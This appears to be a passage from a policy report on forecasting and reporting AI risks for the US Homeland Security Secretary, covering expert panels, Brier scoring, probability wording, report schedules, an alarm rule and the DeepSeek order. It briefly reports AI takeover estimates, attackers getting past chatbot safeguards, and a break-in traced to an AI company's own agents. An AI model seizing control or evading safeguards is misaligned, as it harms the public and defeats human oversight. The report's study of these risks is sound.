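The best-known recent scenario is *AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam reproduces its projection that AI would by now complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. Naam compared this with data from inside AI companies. At an 80 percent success rate, agents could do tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his adjustments, and nine minutes at Google. He concluded that the scenario had overestimated real-world ability more than 100-fold.

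The comparison is a little unfair, because the scenario used a scale based on tidy benchmark tasks and its authors had warned that real work might lag well behind. The 80 percent standard also suits an employer better than a burglar. An attacker may be able to try again, and with a 46 percent chance of success each time, three independent attempts would give

1 − 0.54³ ≈ 0.84.

Agents that fail half the time at a three-hour job may be dangerous well before anyone would trust them to work alone. This does not apply to attacks where the first failure alerts the defenders.

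DHS has made at least one attempt of its own to look ahead. The Science and Technology Directorate's *Risks and Mitigation Strategies for Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Threats* introduces the concepts of adversarial AI and explores future threats, risks and ways to reduce them. CISA's *Partner AI Publications* describes the report's purpose as helping the department take a "risk-informed approach". The report is the closest DHS has come to the forward-looking half of Objective 3.1, but exploring threats is more like writing scenarios than projecting risks. To turn it into a projection, the team would have to make each threat a dated register entry with a probability and add accidents, and someone would have to repeat the exercise.

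### Asking a panel

The probabilities usually have to come from people. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect them that keeps the loudest or most senior person from deciding the answer.

The water-utility risk in the register is that, before 1 January 2028, criminals will use an AI agent to cut off safe tap water for more than 24 hours. The team recruits eight people, including water engineers, intelligence analysts and specialists in AI security, and gives them all the same evidence. Each writes down a probability and the reasons for it without seeing anyone else's. Their estimates might be 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10 and 30 percent.

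A moderator then shows the panel all the answers without names and asks for the reasons behind the highest and the lowest. The discussion might reveal that the person who answered 30 had counted break-ins that never interrupted the water supply. The person who answered 1 had assumed that every large utility could run its pumps by hand, and an engineer explains that some no longer have the staff. Everybody then revises their answer in private, and the new answers are 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. The middle answer is now 3.5 percent and the average is 5. The team should choose which of the two to use before it sees any numbers, so that nobody picks the one that suits the budget. The discussion corrected misunderstandings but did not settle the real disagreement, so the entry should still show the full spread.

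The method's main weakness is that eight people who have read the same three reports do not give eight independent estimates. It also produces a number even when no one knows enough to give one. The bioterrorism model that the National Research Council criticised had this second problem, and a better-run panel would not have fixed it.

### Keeping score

The usual way to score such estimates is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Suppose a forecaster gave 30 percent to an event that did not happen, 80 percent to one that did and 60 percent to another that did not. The average score is

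((0.3 − 0)² + (0.8 − 1)² + (0.6 − 0)²) / 3 ≈ 0.16.

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The forecast of 60 percent accounts for almost three-quarters of the total because squaring gives large errors the most weight.

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. If a forecaster gives 20 percent to fifty different events, about ten of them should happen. A useful forecaster also gives higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't, which statisticians call discrimination. In a town where it rains on 40 percent of days, a forecaster who gives a 40 percent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

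Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, measured both in 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian government intelligence unit made between 2005 and 2011. The average Brier score was 0.074, which they broke down as

0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074.

An analyst who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.240. Discrimination, the ability to tell events that would happen from those that wouldn't, lowered the score by 0.182, and imperfect calibration raised it by 0.016, for a final score of 0.074. In 94 percent of cases, the forecast was above 50 percent for an event that happened or below 50 percent for one that didn't. These results are encouraging for a risk team that will depend on intelligence analysts.

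The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called 75 percent likely happened closer to 90 percent of the time, and those they called 25 percent likely happened closer to 10 percent of the time. They were more underconfident on the questions that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that moving each forecast to a more extreme point on the unit's scale cut the average calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

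The risk team should not copy that correction for rare events. Mandel and Barnes fitted their formula to questions of ordinary likelihood that would be answered within about a year. It would turn the panel's 3.5 percent for the water utility into 0.07 percent, a fiftyfold reduction with no new evidence about the utility. About a fifth of the numeric forecasts in the study had no clear outcome, usually because the analysts had not defined the event precisely enough, which is another reason to word register entries strictly.

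The US intelligence community's research agency tested forecasters on a larger scale in a tournament that began in 2011. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), by Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people about 199 world events over two years. Good forecasters tended to stay accurate, so a department can find them by scoring their forecasts. Forecasters also tended to be more accurate if they were open-minded, knew more about politics, had been trained in probability, or worked in teams whose members shared information and debated their reasons. A risk team could train its forecasters and organise them into such teams at little cost.

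Forecasters have much less history to draw on for AI than for world events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on long-term risks that included questions about AI progress. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, gave a 2.3 percent chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. On that question alone, the superforecasters' Brier score would be about 0.95 and the experts' about 0.84, close to the worst possible score of 1. *AI 2027*, a prominent forecast, instead overestimated progress on real-world work. The team should score forecasts about exams and real-world work separately, and give little weight to a good record on one when it needs an answer about the other.

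### Rare catastrophes

None of this scoring works well for a catastrophe that has never happened. Suppose one expert puts the chance of some disaster next year at 4 percent and another puts it at 0.1 percent. A year without the disaster is only 1.04 times as likely on the second estimate as on the first, so it barely favours the second. It would take decades of such years to tell the two estimates apart, and by then the technology would be different.

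AI takeover is the clearest case. On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a standard method of training AI on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of it within three years. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that even a president could not stop them. He acknowledged that no model or comparable set of past events could supply a number, and that any figure is somebody's opinion.

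He has nevertheless given figures. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) collects several, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) includes another from an interview.

| Event | Condition | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic loss of control (given in September) | None stated | 4% in one year, 15% in three |
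| AI takeover | Companies build AI as fast and as easily as they can | About a coin flip |
| AI powerful enough to overthrow the government | Nobody slows down | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Sustained acceleration of AI progress | None stated | About two-thirds, up from 50% two months earlier |

A newspaper could truthfully report Christiano's estimate as 4 percent or 50 percent. Much of the apparent disagreement among experts arises in the same way, because they mean different events, have different dates in mind, and make different assumptions about what governments will do. Describing a risk in words instead of numbers adds to the confusion. If Christiano's three-year estimate was still near 15 percent in November, then "high" meant about one in seven, and a Secretary who heard only the word might have assumed a much higher probability.

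One key point of real disagreement is how soon AI will speed up its own development. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano argued in his second lecture that the surge of AI results in mathematics in October could be repeated in AI research, though he conceded that AI research is messier and more limited by computing power. Naam thinks the companies' internal data already show that progress on real work is far slower than the alarming forecasts predicted. Christiano himself once expected things to take longer. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, a 2023 interview with Patel, he gave very powerful AI a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40 percent chance by 2040.

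People also disagree about what greater intelligence could achieve. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. If so, even a brilliant AI would have to gather knowledge slowly, and people would have time to notice and respond. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that his case for worry requires only that they eventually surpass humans. This answers Pinker's doubts about measuring intelligence better than his point about experiments. An AI designing a new weapon would still have to test it, though one trying to take over computer networks could practise on copies of the software.

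Motives also matter when judging estimates of risk, but a financial interest is not a reason to discard an estimate. According to Infobae, the website Gizmodo observed that some AI safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do so, but thought it cynical to stop at that explanation. Companies that sell AI have a much larger financial interest in keeping people calm about its risks.

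Argument alone is unlikely to lead AI experts and superforecasters to agree. The 2022 tournament gave participants months to debate and rewarded them for persuading one another. At the end, the typical AI expert still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the typical superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent.

### Reporting the spread to the Secretary

When estimates are spread this way, a Secretary needs to see the groups of experts and what divides them. Averaging the estimates would be a mistake. If eleven experts answer 0.1 percent and one answers 20 percent, the average is about 1.8 percent, which nobody on the panel believes. The median, 0.1 percent, would not reflect the view of the one expert who is seriously worried. The team should also define the event, the date and the assumptions about policy before it asks anyone for a number, so that the remaining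 spread reflects real disagreement. The passage below is an example with invented figures.

Twelve experts estimated the chance that, before 1 January 2030, AI systems take control of a major US government function and officials cannot regain it within a month. They assumed that current laws and company policies continue. Seven gave estimates below 1 percent, mostly because they expect AI research to keep depending on people. Three gave estimates above 10 percent, mostly because they expect it to stop depending on people by 2028. The other two gave estimates in between. Confidence is low because no comparable event has happened.

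The passage doesn't give the single rating that a Secretary may want, but it shows that the two main groups disagree about something that will become visible before 2030. The team can therefore ask both groups now what they expect to see in 2027. If the worried group expects agents to be running whole research projects unaided by the end of that year and the sceptics don't, anyone will be able to check which group was wrong, and the next panel can take that into account.

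## The report to the Secretary and when it is sent

A Secretary of Homeland Security might have fifteen minutes for AI risks in a busy week. The team therefore has to reduce the register's 60 or so entries, many of which have a spread of expert estimates, to about five pages. It also has to decide when to contact the Secretary between reports.

US intelligence agencies already have rules for writing reports like this. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, issued them as Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). The rules bind I&A, the department's intelligence office, but not its policy office, and they don't cover purely law enforcement information, which would include many border records. The Secretary could close both gaps by ordering the whole team to follow the directive.

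### The parts of the report

| Part | Length | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Main judgements | Half a page | The few findings the Secretary most needs |
| Changes since the last issue | Half a page | Each rating that moved, and why |
| Current ratings | One page | About ten risks, with ranges for deaths, dollars and days without service |
| Dated projections | One page | An event, a date and a probability for each, plus results for dates that have passed |
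| Confidence | A line beside each rating or projection | High, moderate or low, with the reason |
| Dissent | Up to half a page | Who disagrees, their own figure and their reason |
| Gaps in evidence | Half a page | What nobody knows, and what it would cost to find out |
| Decisions requested | One separate page | Each decision, its deadline and the office that would act |

The directive tells analysts to put a clear main message up front. That message should be a finding about the country, for example that attackers began exploiting more than twice as many software flaws a day in the second half of 2026. The number of meetings the team held should go in an annex or be left out.

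A rating can change because the danger changed or because the team learned something, and the Secretary needs to know which. If CISA discovers that water utilities' defences were always weaker than the team believed, the old rating was too low, but the danger has not grown since the last report. If a new model makes break-ins easier, the danger has grown and the Secretary may need to act faster. When a major rating has not changed, the report needs only one line about it.

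The directive forbids analysts to state likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. A hurried reader of "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may remember only "high" and "attack". Analysts also have to give the reason for their confidence. The National Intelligence University found unexplained statements of confidence in several US intelligence estimates, including the flawed one of October 2002 on Iraqi weapons. A reader who saw "high confidence" there could not tell whether it was based on many good sources or a few bad ones.

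People who disagree with a rating should write the dissent themselves, because the majority will tend to summarise their argument in its weakest form. Dissent also offers some protection against political pressure, which is a concern at DHS. HSGAC's *Failure to Protect* (2026), a critical Senate committee report, describes a whistleblower's 2020 allegation that DHS leaders told I&A to play down white supremacist violence and play up the threat from Antifa. A leader could still delete a dissent, so the team should keep a signed copy in the register, where a missing page is easier to notice.

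The policy staff should write the page of requested decisions, separately from the analysts who write the rest of the report. Under the directive, analysts must not shape a judgement to support a particular policy, so the team should settle the ratings before the policy staff write the requests.

### A weak judgement and a better one

Both versions below are illustrations with invented figures. The weak one comes first:

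> We assess with moderate confidence that AI-enabled attacks on water systems are a growing concern and could soon cause serious disruption.

Like the vague risk statements discussed earlier, this has no date or defined event, and "moderate confidence" seems to apply to a worry instead of an estimate. A Secretary who read it would have no reason to do anything different on Monday. The corrected version draws on the panel of eight experts described earlier:

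> We estimate a 3.5 percent chance, about 1 in 30, that before 1 January 2028 criminals will use an AI agent to cut off safe tap water for more than 24 hours at a US utility serving at least 100,000 people. The experts' answers ranged from 2 to 12 percent. Our confidence is low, because no such event has happened and the estimate is mostly judgement. We raised it from 2 percent in the last issue after engineers told us that some large utilities no longer have the staff to run their pumps by hand. CISA's analysts would put it at 8 percent, because they expect criminals to copy one another quickly. We would raise our estimate again if an AI agent got into any utility's control system.

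The better version is about four times as long. The extra length matters in a five-page document, which is one reason to limit the report to about ten risks.

### Words and percentages

Many officials prefer words such as "unlikely" to numbers. The Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, and analysts still argue about percentages. Directive 203 is a compromise that lets analysts use words, but only from a fixed scale. They are strongly encouraged not to mix terms from the directive's two sets.

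| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale helps little if readers don't know it. One person may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50 percent and another at least 75 percent, according to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*. Both may use the word consistently for years without noticing the difference.

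Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the directive's probability terms on 924 people. Some readers saw the percentages in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could click to open the full table or hover over a term to see its range, and a control group saw only the words. The brackets were the only format that helped much, though they still left a good deal of misunderstanding. With them, the ranges readers had in mind overlapped the official ones by 66 percent on average, compared with 32 percent in the control group.

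In an experiment with 1,202 people on a similar NATO scale, readers also understood the assessment better when it included numeric ranges, with or without the words (*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, 2021). Putting the ranges in a table at the back of the report works less well. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), describes research on the scale that climate scientists use. Giving readers the conversion table made their interpretations only slightly more consistent, and they tended to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

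A former analyst argues in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that seven steps are too many. The analyst wrote or edited thousands of assessments, and only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. The analyst proposes four broad steps instead, on the grounds that nobody can judge human behaviour to within five percentage points. The complaint is fair for forecasts near the middle of the scale, but having fewer steps would make matters worse for AI risks, since most of the serious ones lie at the bottom. A biological attack with a 0.5 percent chance is below the scale's lowest step, so there is no term for it. The water-utility risk, at 3.5 percent, would be "almost no chance", and a Secretary who read that phrase would disregard the risk.

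The report should therefore always give the number and its range. It can add the approved terms for readers who like words, except at the bottom of the scale, where "about 1 in 30" is clearer than any of those terms.

### Classified, official and public versions

The full report would be classified, because it would draw on intercepted messages, unreleased test results and company secrets. A water utility's manager usually has no security clearance, so the person best placed to fix a weakness there might never learn of it. Outside experts could not correct the report's mistakes.

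An official version, for government staff and selected companies, could go to state police, fusion centers and utilities. The team would have to remove sources' names and anything that identifies a secret method. A utility might then read that criminals are trying a certain kind of break-in without learning which group is behind it or how DHS knows. The team should assume that the public will eventually read this version, because such documents leak. A draft of the department's own threat assessment, marked "For Official Use Only", reached a journalist in January 2026, before DHS had published anything.

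A public version loses the most detail. H.R. 1736, the bill for a yearly assessment of terrorists' use of generative AI, would keep even "For Official Use Only" material out of the part that DHS posts online, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. But some details that officials tend to remove first do little harm in public. The public version should keep probabilities, because an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that experts put a risk at 3.5 percent. It should leave out any list of utilities that cannot run their pumps by hand, which would help an attacker a lot. If the team has to withhold a rating, it should say so where the rating would appear, because readers will otherwise assume that the risk is small.

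### How often comparable reports appear

The Homeland Threat Assessment is a yearly DHS publication close to the one promised in 2020. DHS has prepared it since that year, according to *Leaked Doc*, the journalist Klippenstein's report on a draft of the 2026 edition that he obtained. The latest published edition, for 2025, came out on 2 October 2024. DHS had not released the 2026 edition by 30 July 2026, according to HSGAC, and no later edition is publicly known.

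In the 2025 edition, DHS expected attackers to use generative AI to "incrementally enhance" their ability to write malicious software, find flaws and deceive people, MeriTalk reported. It also expected China and Russia to use the technology in influence campaigns, and terrorists to use it for recruitment. DHS warned that attackers had got around the rules meant to stop chatbots from giving bomb-making instructions. These statements were sensible in October 2024, although DHS worded most of them so that nobody could score them. They are now 26 months old, and AI's effect on cyberattacks is no longer incremental. The leaked 2026 draft has sections on borders, infrastructure, economic security and public safety, but none on AI.

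The intelligence community has kept to its schedule better. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) came out on 18 March with information up to 14 March, so four days can be enough to finish a long government document. A 2020 law requires the report, and the heads of the agencies present it at an open Senate hearing. The hearing probably does more than the law to keep the report on schedule. Congress also required the FBI and DHS to report every year on domestic terrorism. According to HSGAC, they published reports in 2021, 2022 and 2023 and then stopped, and no one had to appear at a televised hearing when the next one was due.

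The 2026 assessment has a section of about a page on AI and mentions it in other sections. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that AI received far more attention than in the two previous years, but that election interference and disinformation, prominent in 2024, had almost vanished. Intelligence analysts may have concluded that this danger had shrunk, or their leaders may have lost interest in it. A section on changes since the last issue would have forced them to explain the change.

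U.S. intelligence agencies can make dated projections of threats. In ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the director, Tulsi Gabbard, testified that the number of missiles able to threaten the country would rise from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by 2035. She predicted that AI would "likely accelerate" cyber threats and urged that people remain in control of it, but gave no figure for any danger from AI.

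The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), whose main concern is people's rights, reports on AI about twice a year. Its first report was *Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2023), and its sixth, *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), came out in February. Each edition covers general developments and a few chosen subjects, such as threats to democracy in summer 2024 (*AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands*, 2024) and AI in recruitment in 2026. A narrow focus keeps each edition manageable, but a danger outside the chosen subjects may have to wait.

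The most useful feature of the authority's reports for DHS is that somebody has to answer them. In August 2025 the Dutch cabinet sent parliament a formal response to one, which the upper house (Eerste Kamer) published as *Kabinetsreactie op de Rapportage AI & Algoritmerisico's Nederland van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2025). The authority still did not get everything it wanted, and in March 2026 it was concerned about slow progress on supervision and about how few AI incidents come to light, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026).

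The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review that governments commissioned at a summit in Britain in 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and they had full control of its content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). The first edition appeared on 29 January 2025 and the second on 3 February 2026. In between, the experts published short updates on capabilities and risks in October and on safeguards in November (International AI Safety Report, *Second Key Update*, 2025). Bengio said the updates were meant to give decision-makers timely information before the next edition (International AI Safety Report). The experts make no policy recommendations and do not rate the danger to any one country, so DHS can use their work as evidence but not as a replacement for its own assessment.

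| Report | Interval | Latest edition | Main shortcoming for the Secretary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Threat Assessment | Yearly in principle | October 2024 | Out of date |
| Annual Threat Assessment | Yearly | March 2026 | About a page on AI |
| Dutch AI and algorithms report | About twice a year | February 2026 | Concerned mainly with rights |
| International AI Safety Report | Yearly, with updates | February 2026 | No ratings for the United States |

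### Why a year is too long

Between the two editions of the International AI Safety Report, the three leading American developers released twelve flagship models, not counting smaller versions, open models or products from other companies.

| Company | Flagship models, 29 January 2025 to 3 February 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 5 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | 5 |
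| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 2 |

That is about one a month. Eight of the twelve came out before the experts published their first update, eight and a half months after the first edition. By then, a Secretary with only the January edition would have been reading about models that several generations of newer products had replaced.

Releases are a crude measure, because some new models hardly change what an attacker can do. Prices give a better sense of how fast a yearly report goes out of date. If the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman and Bye found, then a price printed in a yearly report is 13 times too high by the time the next one appears. In a quarterly report it would be too high by a factor of

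13^0.25 ≈ 1.9.

An error of that size rarely changes a decision, but a 13-fold error can be the difference between a tool that only a government could obtain and one that a gang could.

The report goes to the Secretary every quarter to match the team's review of the register, so each rating is new when it arrives. A monthly report would be more current, but most ratings would not have changed since the last one, and the Secretary would soon stop reading it.

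### A mixed schedule

The team could send one full report and three short updates a year, and add extra reports when events demand them.

| Occasion | What the Secretary gets | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly | Full report, about five pages plus the decisions page | May, before DHS settles its next budget request |
| Quarterly | Two-page update on changed ratings and expired projections | February, August and November |
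| A trigger in the register | One page | Within 24 hours |
| A company's disclosure that bears on infrastructure | One classified page | Within two days of reaching the team |
| An unforeseen event that passes the alarm rule | One page | The same day |

A ten-person team could manage this reporting schedule. If the full report takes 60 days of work, each of the three updates takes 15, and each of six extra reports takes five, the total is 135 days a year. That is less than 6 percent of the team's time.

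The extra reports are the hardest to get right. The team needs a way to choose which events trigger one, and it can't foresee every event that should. A rule for when a warning's benefits outweigh its drawbacks solves both problems.

### The alarm rule

A flood would cost the householder with the basement near the river $20,000, but most of that is damage to the walls, which no warning can prevent. With a few hours' notice, the householder could save $5,000 of belongings by carrying them upstairs. That would take an evening's work, worth about $100, which would be wasted if no flood came.

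Let *p* be the probability that the harm is coming, *L* the loss that a warning would avert and *C* the cost of a false alarm. A warning saves *L* with probability *p* and wastes *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so on average it is worth sending when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

For an unlikely harm, 1 − *p* is close to 1, and the rule becomes simply

*p* × *L* > *C*.

The householder should move the belongings if the chance of a flood is above $100 / $5,000, or 2 percent. The team only needs to know whether the probability is above that threshold.

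*L* is the easiest part to get wrong. It is the loss that the warning would avert, which may be far smaller than the whole loss. If nobody can do anything about a catastrophe in the time available, *L* is zero, and the warning can wait for the next regular issue. If a cheap and effective precaution is available, even a very unlikely harm can justify an alarm.

### Two events of 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good test because the company disclosed it on 16 July without yet knowing who was behind it. The break-in would not have met the trigger in the sample register entry, because Hugging Face is not an infrastructure operator.

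All the figures in this test are invented. Suppose an extra report would have led the Secretary to have CISA ask 2,000 infrastructure operators to check for the same intruder, at five hours each and $100 an hour. The false alarm would cost $1 million. Suppose also that if the intruder had moved on to the operators, the damage would have been $200 million, and the warning would have averted a quarter of it, or $50 million. The threshold is then

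$1 million / $50 million = 2 percent.

With a capable, unidentified attacker still at large, a chance of 3 to 5 percent would have been a reasonable estimate, so the team should have sent the report. Five days later, when OpenAI identified the agents as its own, the probability fell to almost nothing, and the team should have sent a one-line correction. The alarm would have been false, but sending it would still have been right given what anyone outside OpenAI knew. If the warning could have averted only $10 million in losses, however, the threshold would have been 10 percent and the team should not have sent the report.

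The weaknesses that AI companies found in widely used cryptography are a different case, because the answer depends on who receives the alarm. The companies told the NSA and CAISI during the summer. Suppose the risk team had heard in August and had put the chance that an adversary would exploit such a weakness against infrastructure, before operators replaced their encryption, at 1 percent. If starting four months earlier would avert $1 billion of the damage, a warning was worth

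0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million.

A one-page classified report to the Secretary would have cost perhaps $50,000 in staff time, and it would have passed the test even if the team had overestimated the benefit a hundredfold. The Secretary could then have asked CISA to quietly list the utilities that relied on the older encryption.

A public alarm in August would have been much more expensive. Operators might have rushed into faulty replacements, and adversaries would have learned where to look. If those effects had cost $100 million, the public alarm would have failed the test by a factor of ten. By December the calculation had changed, because the NSA had advice ready on what to replace and how to protect systems that could not switch immediately. The team should therefore apply the rule separately to each version of a warning, and again whenever the costs change.

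### Too many alarms, and too few

The rule has an awkward consequence. If the team sends warnings whenever the chance is just above 2 percent, about 49 of every 50 will be false. Each may be justified by itself, but the people who receive them learn from experience. Suppose each false alarm makes a tenth of the remaining recipients stop responding. After ten of them, the share who still respond is

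0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The next warning averts only about a third as much loss, so the threshold for sending it rises from 2 percent to nearly 6 percent. Besides wasting people's time, a false alarm makes every later warning less effective, and the team should count that harm in *C*.

A team can set triggers that together fire too often without realizing it. If each of 60 register entries has a trigger with a 10 percent chance of firing in a given year, the Secretary will receive about six extra reports that year, which seems manageable. At 25 percent there would be about fifteen, more than one a month. Before approving the triggers, the team should add up the expected number of extra reports and tighten the triggers that would fire most often for the least benefit. After a year, it can check how many of the extra reports led the Secretary to act.

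Every alarm also needs an end date, because people gradually stop noticing one that never ends. DHS already sets end dates in its National Terrorism Advisory System, which issues public warnings about terrorism. An advisory issued in June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, expired that September, according to The Independent's *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026).

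DHS's recent problem has been too few warnings. After the United States went to war with Iran early in 2026, DHS issued no new advisory in the first weeks, despite several attacks inside the country. A notice on the advisory system's website said the site had not been updated since 17 February because of a lapse in funding. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) argued that the lapse was not a sufficient explanation. In late April two senior House Democrats were still complaining that the administration had not issued standard threat notifications (Bloomberg Law, *Top Democrats Cite Iran in Push for Homeland Terrorism Hearing*, 2026). DHS maintained that federal officers were still passing intelligence to local officials. Federal agencies circulated a bulletin before the September anniversary of the 2001 attacks (ABC News, *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary*,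 2026).

At least one warning may have been ready in March. According to IBTimes UK's *White House Accused of Blocking FBI Terror Warnings* (2026), the FBI, DHS and the National Counterterrorism Center had prepared a joint bulletin about the threat, but DHS told the White House before publication and officials there put it on hold. The story comes from the Daily Mail, which relied on an unnamed senior DHS official. HSGAC's account comes from the same newspaper, so it is not independent confirmation. Officials can have good reasons to hold a bulletin, such as weak evidence.

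An extra report to the Secretary is easier to protect than a public bulletin, because it stays inside the department. The Secretary should give the head of the team a standing order to send one directly, without clearance from any other office, when a trigger fires or the alarm rule is met. The Secretary then decides whether to warn anyone else, and the register should record when the report arrived and what the Secretary decided.

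## Turning findings into decisions and checking the process

A Secretary can agree with a report and still not act on it, so the team should ask for a written answer to each request on the decisions page and keep the answer in the register, next to the risk it concerns.

### The decision record

This record continues the example of the water utilities. The decision and its details are invented.

| Field | Example |
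|---|---|
| Finding | Some large water utilities no longer have the staff to run their pumps by hand |
| Decision requested | CISA pays for training at 40 utilities |
| Secretary's answer | Yes for 25, no for 15 |
| Reason for refusal | State governments already plan to train staff at the 15 |
| Owner | A named CISA official |
| Deadline | 30 September 2027 |
| Proof of completion | Each utility supplies water for 24 hours with its pumps under manual control |
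| Next check | The November 2027 update |

The proof field stops the owner from reporting success as soon as the course ends. A utility might send two engineers on the course, lose both to other employers and be no safer than before.

A refusal can be sensible, since the Secretary must also fund hurricane response and work against smuggling. The team needs to know the reason because it determines what to do next. If the Secretary doubts the evidence, the team should look for better evidence. If DHS has no legal power to act, the Secretary can ask Congress for it. If the money has run out, the request can go into the next budget.

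Officials who expect a subpoena may not want to write their reasons down, and some will write only "noted", which leaves their decision unclear. The team could accept a one-sentence reason, count 30 days without a reply as a refusal, and list the refusal in its next quarterly update so that no request is ignored without a record.

### The DeepSeek order

In July 2026, DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin acted on a finding about an AI risk by ordering federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that gives its AI models away, and to remove any DeepSeek products they already had.

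The order started with the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which Congress created in 2018, a year after DHS barred agencies from using products from the Russian software company Kaspersky. An official from the White House budget office chairs the council, and its members include DHS, the intelligence community and the Defense, Justice and Commerce departments, according to the Federal Register. The council investigates suppliers and recommends orders to the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for military systems and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. Each official can adopt, change or reject a recommendation. The council does not publish its recommendations but notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to respond, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025).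 The supplier can also challenge an order in a federal appeals court.

Mullin said he issued his order because DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where the government has wide powers to obtain it, and because federal employees could reveal sensitive information in what they type. He also cited research that had found critical flaws in the company's iPhone app, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence issued similar orders without explaining them.

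An agency that wanted to keep a DeepSeek product had 60 days to request an exception. It had to explain why it needed one, for example because it could not otherwise do essential work, and how it would limit the risk. CISA rules on the requests in writing, and the Secretary must review the order every year, according to ExecutiveGov (2026). MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products* reports that a dedicated CISA team oversees the removal.

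| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 January 2025 | The Pentagon's IT agency starts blocking DeepSeek |
| 24 July 2026 | Mullin signs the order, which takes effect at once |
| 22 September 2026 | The 60 days for requesting exceptions end |
| 20 October 2026 | DHS publishes the order |
| July 2027 | First yearly review due |

Nearly 18 months passed between the first block and the civilian order. In that time the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department barred DeepSeek from their own devices, while other agencies could still use it. The delay may be partly because the council had little practice. The first order under the 2018 law, against the Swiss company Acronis, came only in September 2025.

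The three-month gap before publication is harder to justify. Contractors have to look for DeepSeek in what they supply to civilian agencies and report anything they find within three business days, according to Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). A contractor that sold an agency DeepSeek-based software in August may not have known about the order.

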